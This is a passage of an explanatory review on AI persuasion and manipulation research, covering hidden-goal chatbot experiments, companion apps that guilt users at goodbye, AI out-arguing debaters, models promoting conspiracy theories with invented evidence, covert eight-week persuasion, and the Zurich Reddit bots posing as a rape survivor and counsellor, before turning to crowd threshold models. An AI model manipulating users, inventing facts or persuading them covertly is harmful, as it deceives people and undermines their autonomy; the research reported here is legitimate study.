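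So the number of manipulative cues in a chatbot's replies poorly predicts how many people it will influence. Much of the effect may have come from ordinary one-sided argument. A conversation also lets people ask questions and holds their attention longer than a card does, which may explain part of the result in finance, where the subject was technical.

Results from one country did not reliably apply to another. Indian participants differed from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the British and Americans were often alike. In policy and health, Indian participants strengthened their beliefs less often but were more willing to sign, donate, pay or see an adviser. These comparisons combine the chatbot groups with the card group, so they do not show that Indians are easier for a chatbot to manipulate. The Indian participants may have been more willing to agree to whatever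 the study offered.

Akbulut and colleagues measured everything immediately after the conversation, with only a few dollars at stake. Nobody knows whether the people who changed their minds about the funds would have thought the same a week later, or if their savings had been at stake.

### Why another experiment found larger effects

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues reported more dramatic results from 233 people. Each participant considered three imaginary situations, which were either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each situation came with four options, one good and three harmful. A harmful purchase might be a product that probably didn't exist, or a cheap one with a costly subscription. A harmful response to an emotional problem might be to blame oneself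 for everything.

Participants rated the options, talked with an AI agent for at least ten turns and rated them again. All the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One tried to help. Another had a hidden goal of promoting a particular harmful option, and a scoring scheme gave it 100 points for success, 50 for any other harmful option and nothing for the good one. A third had the same goal and scoring scheme, plus a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature.

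| Share of decisions that shifted to a harmful option | Helpful agent | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and list of tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

The abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases, 35.8% with the helpful agent and 62.3% with the agent that had a hidden goal, but the gap is large in both sets of figures.

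These effects look larger than Google DeepMind's partly because the comparison group talked to a helpful agent that guided people toward the good option. In purchases, 31.7% of that group's decisions switched to the good option, compared with about 5% among people who talked to a manipulative agent. The gap between the groups therefore combines the harm of bad advice with the benefit of good advice. Akbulut and colleagues compared their chatbot with cards that were one-sided in the same way, so the difference was bound to be smaller.

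The task was also easier for a manipulator. People were choosing unbranded products for an imaginary shopper, so they had little reason to defend their first opinion and nothing to lose by changing it. The agents could also invent facts. The outcome was a rating, and Akbulut and colleagues also found smaller effects when they asked people to act. For financial opinions alone, the two studies' results are fairly similar. Among people who started on the other side, the share who switched was 27 to 30 percentage points higher with Akbulut and colleagues' chatbot than with the cards.

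Both studies found that explicit tactics added little. Sabour and colleagues' list did not increase harmful choices, but it may have made the agent's motives easier to spot. In the purchasing tasks, 28.9% of people who talked to the agent with the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13.2% for the agent without it. Most still called both agents helpful. The agent without the list was also equipped to manipulate people. Its instructions were to consider the person's beliefs, emotions and weaknesses before each reply, and GPT-4o had presumably learned many manipulation tactics in training.

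The researchers rightly screened out people with reported mental or physical health conditions, so the study can't show how such an agent would affect the people most likely to be harmed.

### Biases that nobody planned to exploit

Unlike these two studies, *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026) isolated particular cognitive biases, testing 1,648 people. A chatbot presented six classic choice problems and varied either the wording or which option it described as already in place. In two of the three problems about existing arrangements, people favoured whichever option the chatbot called current. This status quo bias also helps explain why defaults work.

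In some problems, the effect of wording depended on the conversation that came before. Some people first answered easy questions, such as whether they liked pop music. Others had to compare several performers by their fees, ratings and number of shows, and remember the details. In a problem about a risky choice, the effect of wording after the easy conversation was weak, equivalent to moving a 50% share to about 60%, and could have been due to chance. After the demanding conversation, it was equivalent to moving a 50% share to about 83%. A problem about public transport showed a similar pattern, but one about restaurants did not, and the demanding conversation did not affect status quo bias.

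An operator could exploit this by tiring people before asking them to decide, but a badly designed customer-service chatbot might also tire them by accident.

Summaries are another possible source of accidental influence, because the reader may never see the original. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarise news interviews and Amazon reviews of electronics. Another model classified each original and summary as positive, negative or neutral, and the two classifications differed in 21.86% of cases. In 5.94% of cases, the summary was noticeably more similar to the beginning of the text than to the middle, so readers could get too much of what came first.

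Most of the changes were mild, such as a positive review or a negative interview becoming neutral. Complete reversals between positive and negative made up less than 3% of cases for most combinations of model and text, and 4% for the worst. The models were small or old, so these rates may not apply to current ones. Alessa and colleagues did not show the summaries to readers, but assumed from earlier research on framing that a change of tone would influence people's decisions.

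In the Amazon reviews, the models most often erred by toning down praise. Errors equally likely in every direction would mislead individuals without favouring anyone, but this consistent tilt could matter to a seller with thousands of reviews, even if no one intended it.

### Products that make it hard to leave

Many websites and apps steer users with what designers call dark patterns, such as hidden opt-out buttons, confusing menus and subscriptions that are easy to start and hard to cancel. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which subtle dark patterns more than doubled the share of people who signed up for a dubious service, and aggressive ones provoked a backlash.

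Shi and colleagues extend the term to conversation, where flattery or a biased answer can steer users as a misleading button does. Their definition includes behaviour that emerges from training without anyone designing it. When they showed 34 people pairs of replies, one manipulative and one neutral, participants readily noticed false claims of authority, commercial bias and intrusive personal questions. They often missed flattery, politeness and long-windedness, which they took for normal chatbot behaviour. Some preferred a reply even after recognising it as manipulative, because it was comforting or entertaining. The study is too small to show how often people notice manipulation, and its participants knew they were supposed to judge the replies.

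Companion apps, which offer users an artificial friend or partner, have a commercial reason to prolong conversations. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations on each app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then said it was leaving.

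| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps is 37.4%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included claiming to need the user, demanding an answer, hinting at something the user would miss, and role-playing physical restraint. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, shows that a companion app can operate without any of these tactics. It is less clear whether the other companies planned these replies. On Character.ai, for example, users create the characters, and some may have made theirs clingy on purpose.

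De Freitas and colleagues tested the tactics by having 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. People who received a polite farewell stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. All the manipulative replies kept people longer. The most effective was a hint that the companion had one more thing to say, after which people stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. When the companion pleaded that it needed them, people stayed for 42 seconds.

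The largest increase, which De Freitas and colleagues describe as up to 14-fold, amounts to less than a minute and a half. In a sample of people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, 75.4% repeated that they were leaving, and many wrote only to be polite. Guilt did not explain why people stayed, although several of the replies seemed designed to cause it. The hint worked through curiosity, while other tactics made people angry enough to write back. Guilt might be stronger in someone who has talked to the same companion for months, but a single session can't test this.

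The tactic also has limited reach because many users never say goodbye. In three sets of real conversations with other chatbots, only 12% to 23% contained a farewell, although the share was higher in long conversations. In a further experiment, manipulative farewells made people more inclined to stop using the app and to criticise it to others, especially when the companion's messages were needy or coercive.

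### What a model adds to older methods

A salesman can also flatter, frame choices and plead. A language model might improve on him by reading people more accurately, adapting to each reply, or making far more attempts. The evidence for these advantages is uneven.

Pilli and Nallur measured part of the first. They gave several models a participant's age, sex and other basic details, along with the conversation up to the decision, and asked them to predict what the participant would choose. Including the earlier conversation improved the predictions for some problems but not for others. The conversation had dealt with unrelated matters such as music, so even this partial improvement is notable. But nobody used the predictions to adjust the wording, so the study didn't test whether they could help change a choice. Sabour and colleagues gave every agent the participant's personality scores,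 so their study can't show whether the scores helped.

No one has yet isolated the benefit of adapting to each reply. Akbulut and colleagues compared a chatbot that adapted with cards that did not, but the two differed in many other ways. A fair test would compare a live conversation with an equally long text on the same subject that did not change with the reader's answers. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary responded to each player in the game with the squares, but they did not compare it with one that couldn't.

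An adversary can practise on an imitation of people before it tries to influence anyone. Dezfouli and colleagues provide evidence that this works. Their adversary did almost as well with people as with the imitation it had practised on, steering 70% of people's choices compared with 76% of the imitation's. But the imitation had to be good, because an adversary that had practised on a standard learning algorithm instead of on human data steered only 58% of the choices made by the imitation of people.

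Imitating someone in conversation is much harder than predicting which square they will pick. When Akbulut and colleagues had language models play the participants, the chatbot used manipulative cues in 64.5% of its replies when explicitly steered, about twice the rate with real people. They attribute the difference to how real and simulated participants behave. A chatbot that learned to manipulate simulated people might therefore learn tactics that work poorly on real ones.

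Many attempts can also mean approaching millions of people, or the same person every day. None of these studies measured what that would cost or how the effects would add up. In Sabour and colleagues' emotional tasks, people seemed slightly more likely to make harmful choices in later conversations, but this could be due to chance. Repetition also gives people more opportunities to notice the manipulation. Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), a later summary of the companion research, reports that curiosity did less to keep people talking when they sensed manipulative intent.

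## How persuasive is AI in open argument, and does the effect carry over to daily life?

Explicit manipulative tactics added so little in those experiments that ordinary argument may account for most of a chatbot's influence. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against champion debaters and professional canvassers, the hardest test of AI argument so far. Across four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. The researchers released the paper in June 2026 and revised it in November, after contacting participants again to see which effects had lasted.

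### Against debaters and canvassers

In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a persuader and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a human or one of six AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

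The human persuaders were 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals they expected to argue best, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
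| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI models moved opinion by about 13 points on average. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% came to support it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. Once the researchers allowed for chance, no individual human did better than the AI average.

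Then 43 of the debaters came back for about eight hours with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written at any point. They began to write longer messages with more facts, but they moved opinion by only about one point more than before, which could be due to chance. The AI still led by 4.1 points.

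The AI no longer did better than the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly human length and speed. The debaters had been writing about 54 words per message and taking a minute and a half over each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. With the limits in place, the estimated difference was zero, give or take about 1.7 points.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Some talked to Claude Opus 4.6, which told them in concrete terms what a donation would achieve. Others talked to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, people gave 21p more after talking to the AI and 7p more after talking to a canvasser.

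The AI was therefore about three times as effective, but the difference was less than 15p. Linch objects that a result about fractions of a pound may not carry over to real donations. According to its own records, the firm had raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each. The canvassers earned £140 an hour for taking part, so a ten-minute conversation that brought in 7p cost about £23.

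Most of the effect on opinion faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

### The number of claims

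The slowed-down AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with 37 at full speed. People rated its arguments as weaker and said they learned less from it, but their sense of being understood fell only about half as much. Across the groups of humans and AI models, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. This correlation rests on only 13 group averages, and groups that make more claims may differ in other ways.

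An earlier project provides better evidence because the researchers assigned persuasive strategies at random. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points. Models told to provide facts and evidence moved it by 10.6 points, more than with any other strategy.

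Moral reframing and deep canvassing, two methods with a good reputation among human campaigners, did worse than the plain instruction. Moral reframing presents a policy in terms of the listener's values. In deep canvassing, the persuader asks sympathetic questions and draws out the listener's experience.

A discussion with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and about 36% to 42% of the discussion's effect remained after a month.

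The 2025 experiments also show that a persuader does not need the largest model. The researchers estimated that training a model with ten times the computing power would add 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had given them different post-training, the training that follows a model's initial learning from text.

The researchers also trained a separate model to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At each turn, a chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted score. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, about the same as the older version of GPT-4o. Someone with modest resources could therefore build a highly persuasive chatbot without going through a large company or its safeguards.

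More persuasive AI was usually less accurate. When the newer version of GPT-4o was told to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. For an average combination, 16% of claims were inaccurate.

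The false claims don't seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. Models may make false claims because they run out of good facts when they have to produce 25 in ten minutes. These claims are still bad for the listener, because people are poor at noticing them. In the 2026 experiments, the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated (r = 0.05) to whether people felt their partner had lied. By El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, a model that wins an argument by misrepresenting the facts is manipulating people, however reasonable it sounds.

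### Personal data and the urge to argue back

Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation made AI only slightly more persuasive, though many people since Cambridge Analytica have expected personal data to be its great advantage. They told models what each person thought about the issue and why, and they trained models on data that included people's age, sex and politics. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average and never more than one point.

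Adapting to a person may still make a model more persuasive. Every model in these experiments could respond to what the person wrote, so the comparison measures only what a profile adds to an ordinary conversation. A profile appears to add very little in political arguments.

People may also be easier to persuade when they think they are talking to an AI. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments he ran with a colleague on questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

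In pilot studies, people said an AI was harder to persuade than a human. Many thought it had no real opinions, or that its position was fixed in advance, so they saw little point in trying to persuade it. People who keep quiet for this reason also stop defending their own view.

This probably doesn't explain why AI beat the debaters, since nobody told those participants what they were talking to. But it casts doubt on the idea that people are safe as long as a chatbot identifies itself. A label might even make them argue less. Exercise times are easy to give way on, though, and people may be more willing to argue with a machine about abortion or immigration.

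### Arguing for conspiracy theories

If people can't tell true claims from false ones, a model should be able to talk them into a false belief about as easily as out of one. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then talked to a model that argued either for or against the theory. An automated check rated about nine in ten of the theories in the first three experiments as false.

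| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

On average, arguing for the truth gave the AI no consistent advantage. OpenAI's safeguards made almost no difference to GPT-4o, which argued for the theory in 97% of conversations with or without them. People also rated the model that promoted conspiracy theories as more informative and less adversarial than the one that argued against them. Very large changes of mind were more often toward the truth. With GPT-4o without safeguards, 16% of people moved at least 40 points away from the theory when the model argued against it, compared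 with 7% who moved that far toward it when the model argued in favour.

Instructing GPT-4o to use accurate and truthful arguments reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories by roughly two-thirds, while its ability to argue against them hardly changed. In about 15% of conversations it did not promote the theory at all, and often ended up arguing against it. When it did promote the theory, it was 64% as effective as before. The remaining effect came largely from true facts chosen and arranged to suggest something false. Fact-checkers can do little about this because each statement is true on its own.

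GPT-5.2 behaved similarly without the instruction. The researchers allowed it to invent evidence, as they did with the three other recent models, but it argued for the conspiracy theory it was supposed to promote in only 21% of conversations. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points among the people who talked to it. In these conversations, 3.6% of its claims were false, compared with 41% for Claude Opus 4.6, 82% for Grok 4 and 89% for Gemini 3 Pro. A company can therefore build a capable model that mostly refuses to promote conspiracy theories, but in early 2026 most had not.

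Corrections more than reversed the effect. After the unguarded GPT-4o had argued for a theory, the researchers told people that it had misled them, and a second AI rebutted its false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. One participant was 49% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, 99% sure after talking to the standard GPT-4o, and 10% sure after the correction.

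The correction was made under ideal conditions. It came within minutes, from a source that knew exactly what the person had just heard, and it began with an admission of deceit. People misled by a chatbot at home will rarely get a correction like this.

The models had less influence on what people were willing to say in public. Costello and colleagues asked some participants to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share it. When the models argued against a theory, the share of people who would post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude or Grok argued for one, that share rose by about 9 points, which could be due to chance. Nobody posted anything, but the result suggests a propagandist could convince many people who then keep their new belief to themselves.

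People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users were harder to persuade. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) also reports that people who trusted language models were more susceptible, as were agreeable and extraverted people. Its participants remained somewhat attached to their original opinions even after repeated AI arguments.

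### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to discuss a particular subject. Most people use chatbots for other things, such as recipes or spreadsheets, so a company that wanted to influence them would have to insert its message into unrelated conversations. The chatbot Grok did this clumsily in May 2025, when it inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, but a more careful attempt might go unnoticed.

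For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot service to test whether the effect carries over to daily life. They recruited voters in three American states and gave them four weeks to get used to the service. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for the next eight weeks.

- One group used the ordinary chatbot.
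- For another group, the chatbot quietly argued against the person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally.
- The remaining group used the ordinary chatbot and then, at the end, had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. The researchers also treated one survey question, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as a hypothetical referendum. Covert argument would have shifted the vote by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, and the open conversation would have shifted it by 21 points.

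These figures allow a rough comparison of the two methods. If a company covertly influences 100,000 users, a 1-point shift gives it 1,000 extra votes. An open conversation gains 0.21 votes on average, so gaining 1,000 votes takes about 4,800 conversations (1,000 / 0.21). The 1-point estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from −1.6 to 3.7. The results in standard deviations are more precise, and by that measure covertly influencing 100,000 users is worth about 9,400 open conversations. By either estimate, open argument is at least ten times as effective per person.

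The comparison slightly favors open persuasion. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while people in the covert group might have last seen an argument about basic income weeks earlier, leaving time for its effect to fade. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject within the previous day, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations. These people may differ from the rest, but the figure suggests that fading explains some of the gap, but less than half.

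The effect was small partly because basic income seldom came up. The researchers chose the subject because it touches on jobs, money and AI, and they paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested economic topics on the home page, but 40% of the group still never encountered it. Other subjects would have been even harder to work into conversations, since abortion appeared in 0.04% of them and immigration in 0.3%.

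Even when the chatbot did raise basic income covertly, it said little about it, using about 54 words in a typical conversation compared with 212 in the open one. People whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to raise the topic received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those whose habits gave it few, but their views changed no more. This fits the finding that AI persuades by supplying many facts, which a chatbot can't do in passing.

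The covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though they did not use it measurably less during the experiment. A company that pushed harder would presumably persuade and annoy more users, and it would be easier for outside auditors to catch.

A determined company could probably achieve a larger effect. The researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, kept it restrained and gave it no special training. They also told participants that they were in a study and might see persuasive material. But few people have strong views on basic income, so views on a subject such as gun control would probably be harder to change. A company with 100 million users would not need a large effect. If the 1-point estimate is right and carried over to all of them, covert persuasion would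 move a million votes with one altered instruction. To move as many through open persuasion, nearly five million people would have to agree to take part in an argument.

### The Reddit experiment

Researchers from the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who did not know they were part of an experiment. They used r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes the poster's mind, the poster can award it a "delta". According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the researchers' bots posted 1,783 comments over about four months and received 137 deltas, or nearly 8 for every 100 comments.

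The Reddit bots seem to have been far more persuasive than most people. PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* reported that they were three to six times as persuasive as humans, and Linch cites a result that placed them at the 98th percentile of the forum's users. But people go to this forum to have their views challenged, and a delta, which marks a changed view, is easy to give. The comparison may also favor the bots because people sometimes dash off comments, while the bots' only purpose was to win deltas.

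The bots also posed as a survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, as 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* revealed. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* adds that another bot searched people's profiles to tailor the replies to them. The published accounts do not separate the effect of the arguments from that of the false identities or the tailoring. A reader who concedes to a man describing his own rape may do so out of sympathy or reluctance to contradict him.

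The researchers told the forum's moderators only after the experiment. None of the people they argued with had agreed to take part, and some may have been confiding in an invented victim or counsellor. In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025), the moderators objected that "people do not come here to discuss their views with AI". They also noted that OpenAI had studied persuasion using data from the same forum without experimenting on anyone who had not consented.

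The university stood by its approval of the study but warned the lead researcher, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and threatened legal action, as 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported. The researchers decided not to publish their results.

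### Why so little shows up outside experiments

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, found almost no sign that AI was winning the American midterm elections of November 2026, though one might expect this if AI can out-argue world champions. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, which they said were not very effective. A few used chatbots to text voters. One campaign reported that 1.7% of the voters it contacted replied and that 10% to 20% of those stayed in contact for an hour or more, which is about two or three in every thousand contacted.

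Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because the participants had volunteered their attention. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also thinks getting someone's attention is the hard part. He cites an estimate that a campaign would pay $48 to $75 for each voter it persuaded with a language model, compared with $100 by traditional means. The saving is only 25% to 52%, even though the model's text costs almost nothing, because the estimate includes the cost of reaching people.

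Scarce attention is the best-supported explanation, because Velez and colleagues measured it directly. A chatbot needs a person's attention for long enough to make a case. Scarce attention explains why few people replied to campaign texts and why many users never heard about basic income, but not why the people who did receive the covert message barely changed their views.

Most experiments also measure people's opinions before they hear any reply to the AI, whereas voters hear from relatives, newspapers and the other party. Costello and colleagues' corrections show how much persuasion a good reply can undo. If both sides use AI, their efforts may largely cancel out. This can't have happened with AI advertising in the midterms, because Republicans did about 90% of the spending, though Democrats could still reply without AI.

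AI persuasion may be having an effect that nobody can see. Tadepalli argues that successful AI advertising would have helped Republicans do better than the polls predicted, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence against an effect, because polls go wrong for many reasons and a four-point error could easily hide a one-point effect. Advertisements also differ from the long conversations that work in experiments. Still, the results make it unlikely that AI persuasion is having the very large effect suggested by Altman's phrase "superhuman persuasion".

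Foreign propaganda raises the same difficulty. OpenAI's first report on covert operations that used its models described five, none of which reached much of a real audience. Many such operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. But investigators can only report the operations they catch, which may be the clumsiest.

Linch suggests that people may not yet be using the models' full persuasive ability. Ethics committees forbid researchers to deceive participants as a criminal would, and most experimenters may lack the skill to set up a model to persuade well. When OpenAI had people rate arguments that GPT-4o wrote on the Reddit forum's topics, the model scored at about the 78th percentile of human commenters. The Zurich bots, which used the same model but were free to deceive, reached the 98th. Linch considers the Zurich experiment unethical and,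 for that reason, more realistic, since real manipulators will lie too.

One percentile is based on paid raters and the other on deltas, so we can't use them to tell how much the lying helped. Still, the large gains from special training in 2025 make it plausible that a well-resourced persuader could do better than the campaigns of 2026. Most of those campaigns spent their money on advertisements and made little use of conversation, where AI is strongest.

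Attention would be less of an obstacle if people brought political questions to a chatbot themselves, but such conversations seem to be rare. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, about five weeks before the midterms. About 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for advice on how to vote. People who raise politics with a chatbot are also likely to be the most politically engaged, and their opinions tend to be the hardest to change.

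## How have mass movements formed, and how much did propaganda contribute?

Chatbot experiments measure changed opinions and small donations. Joining a mass movement requires more, because members give up time, money or safety, and most will do so only if they expect others to join them.

### Crowds, leaders and true believers

In *The Crowd* (1895), the French writer Gustave Le Bon argued that people in a crowd lose their individual judgement. He claimed that they feel anonymous, catch each other's emotions and accept suggestions much as a hypnotised person does. He thought a leader could therefore move them by repeating a simple assertion, without giving reasons. Le Bon relied mainly on anecdotes, many of them from the French Revolution, and he disliked popular politics. His picture of the crowd still influences how people think about demagogues.

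Eric Hoffer, a San Francisco dockworker, paid more attention to the followers. *The True Believer* (1951) describes people so dissatisfied with their own lives that they join a movement to escape themselves. They want certainty and care less about what the doctrine says, so the same person might become a communist or a fascist. Hoffer thought the very poor were usually too busy surviving to join, and that people who had recently lost something were better recruits.

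Hoffer thought propaganda could put into words what people already half believed but could not persuade the unwilling, and that it worked best with coercion behind it. He had no data either, and his account of converts as frustrated people leaves out the frustrated people who never join a movement.

### Grievances, organisations and friends

Grievances are much more common than movements. The sociologists John McCarthy and Mayer Zald argued in 1977 that discontent alone explains little, and that a movement also needs money, meeting places and people with time to organise. When the police in Montgomery, Alabama, arrested Rosa Parks in 1955 for refusing to give up her bus seat, a local women's group printed tens of thousands of leaflets overnight calling for a boycott. The leaflets helped start the boycott, but it lasted more than a year because black churches raised money and ran a car pool.

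Personal ties help explain who joins a movement. In 1964, the Freedom Summer campaign took mostly white students to Mississippi to register black voters, which was dangerous work. Doug McAdam (1986) compared 720 applicants who went with 239 who withdrew. Both groups strongly supported civil rights, but those who went belonged to more political organisations and had more activist experience and more close ties to other participants. People choose friends who share their commitments, so the friendships may not have caused all of the difference in who went. Small sects also recruit largely through friends and relatives.

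The Nazis benefited from social ties too. Shanker Satyanath, Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth (2017) counted clubs, including choirs and gymnastics societies, in 229 German towns. Where clubs were one standard deviation more common, people joined the Nazi party at least 15% faster. This is evidence against the view that movements recruit mainly among the lonely.

### One person's threshold

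Friends matter partly because few people want to act alone. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, modeled this by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must be taking part before that person joins. The risk of arrest in a riot falls as the crowd grows, so a cautious person may join a large riot but not a small one.

Suppose 100 people are standing in a square.

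- **Everyone joins.** One person has a threshold of 0, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. This brings in the person with threshold 1, those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot.
- **Only one joins.** The crowd is the same, except that the person with threshold 1 now has a threshold of 2. The first person breaks a window, but everyone else is waiting to see at least two rioters, so the riot stops there.
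- **One false participant restarts the riot.** Someone in the second crowd only appears to be rioting. The two people with threshold 2 now see two rioters and join. That makes four, which is enough for the people with thresholds 3 and 4, and eventually all 100 real people riot.

In general, if F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and r is the share now taking part, the share taking part at the next step is F(r). The crowd stops growing when F(r) = r.

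Granovetter points out that a newspaper would report the first crowd as a mob of radicals and the second as solid citizens watching one troublemaker, although the two crowds are almost identical. It is therefore risky to infer what people want from what a crowd does. He was arguing against the older view that crowds are irrational, and everyone in his model weighs benefits and drawbacks sensibly.

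In the model, a false signal of support, such as one planted participant, can bring in 99 real participants without changing anybody's opinion. Hiding a participant can keep others from joining. If nobody in the first crowd notices the broken window, nobody else joins. A government that fears protest therefore has a reason to stop people from seeing how many others are protesting.

But whoever plants the false participant has to know where the gap in thresholds is. If the missing threshold is 40 instead of 1, the riot stops at 40 people, and a false participant makes no difference to its final size until the riot gets that far. If the people with thresholds of 1 and 2 both had a threshold of 3 instead, one false participant would not be enough to keep the riot growing.

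Granovetter also modelled a crowd whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. As he increased the standard deviation, the final number of rioters rose slowly to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 when the standard deviation passed about 12.2. No organiser could measure a real crowd's thresholds that precisely.

Chance adds to the uncertainty. If every threshold from 0% to 99% is equally common in a city, and crowds of 100 form at random, about 37% of the crowds will contain nobody willing to start a riot. Another 14% will have one person willing to start but nobody with a threshold of 1% to join them. So about half the crowds will produce at most one rioter, even though all are drawn from the same population.

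Friendships can also change the result. Suppose a man will join once half the crowd has, and 48 of the 100 people are rioting. If 15 of his 20 friends are rioting and he gives friends double weight, the riot looks to him like 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and he joins. When Granovetter's team simulated such friendships, the most common result for the crowd in which everyone had joined was now a single rioter. The crowd that had stopped at one rarely got beyond five or ten. In this model, then, friendships often prevent a full cascade but rarely turn a failed one into a large riot. A planted stranger would also have less influence than a friend.

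Real crowds may be less delicate than this. Macy and Evtushenko found in *Threshold Models Revised* that outcomes become more predictable if people sometimes act at random, because somebody will occasionally join early and fill a gap. A false participant would then make less difference, since the gap might soon have been filled anyway.

### Do people really wait for others?

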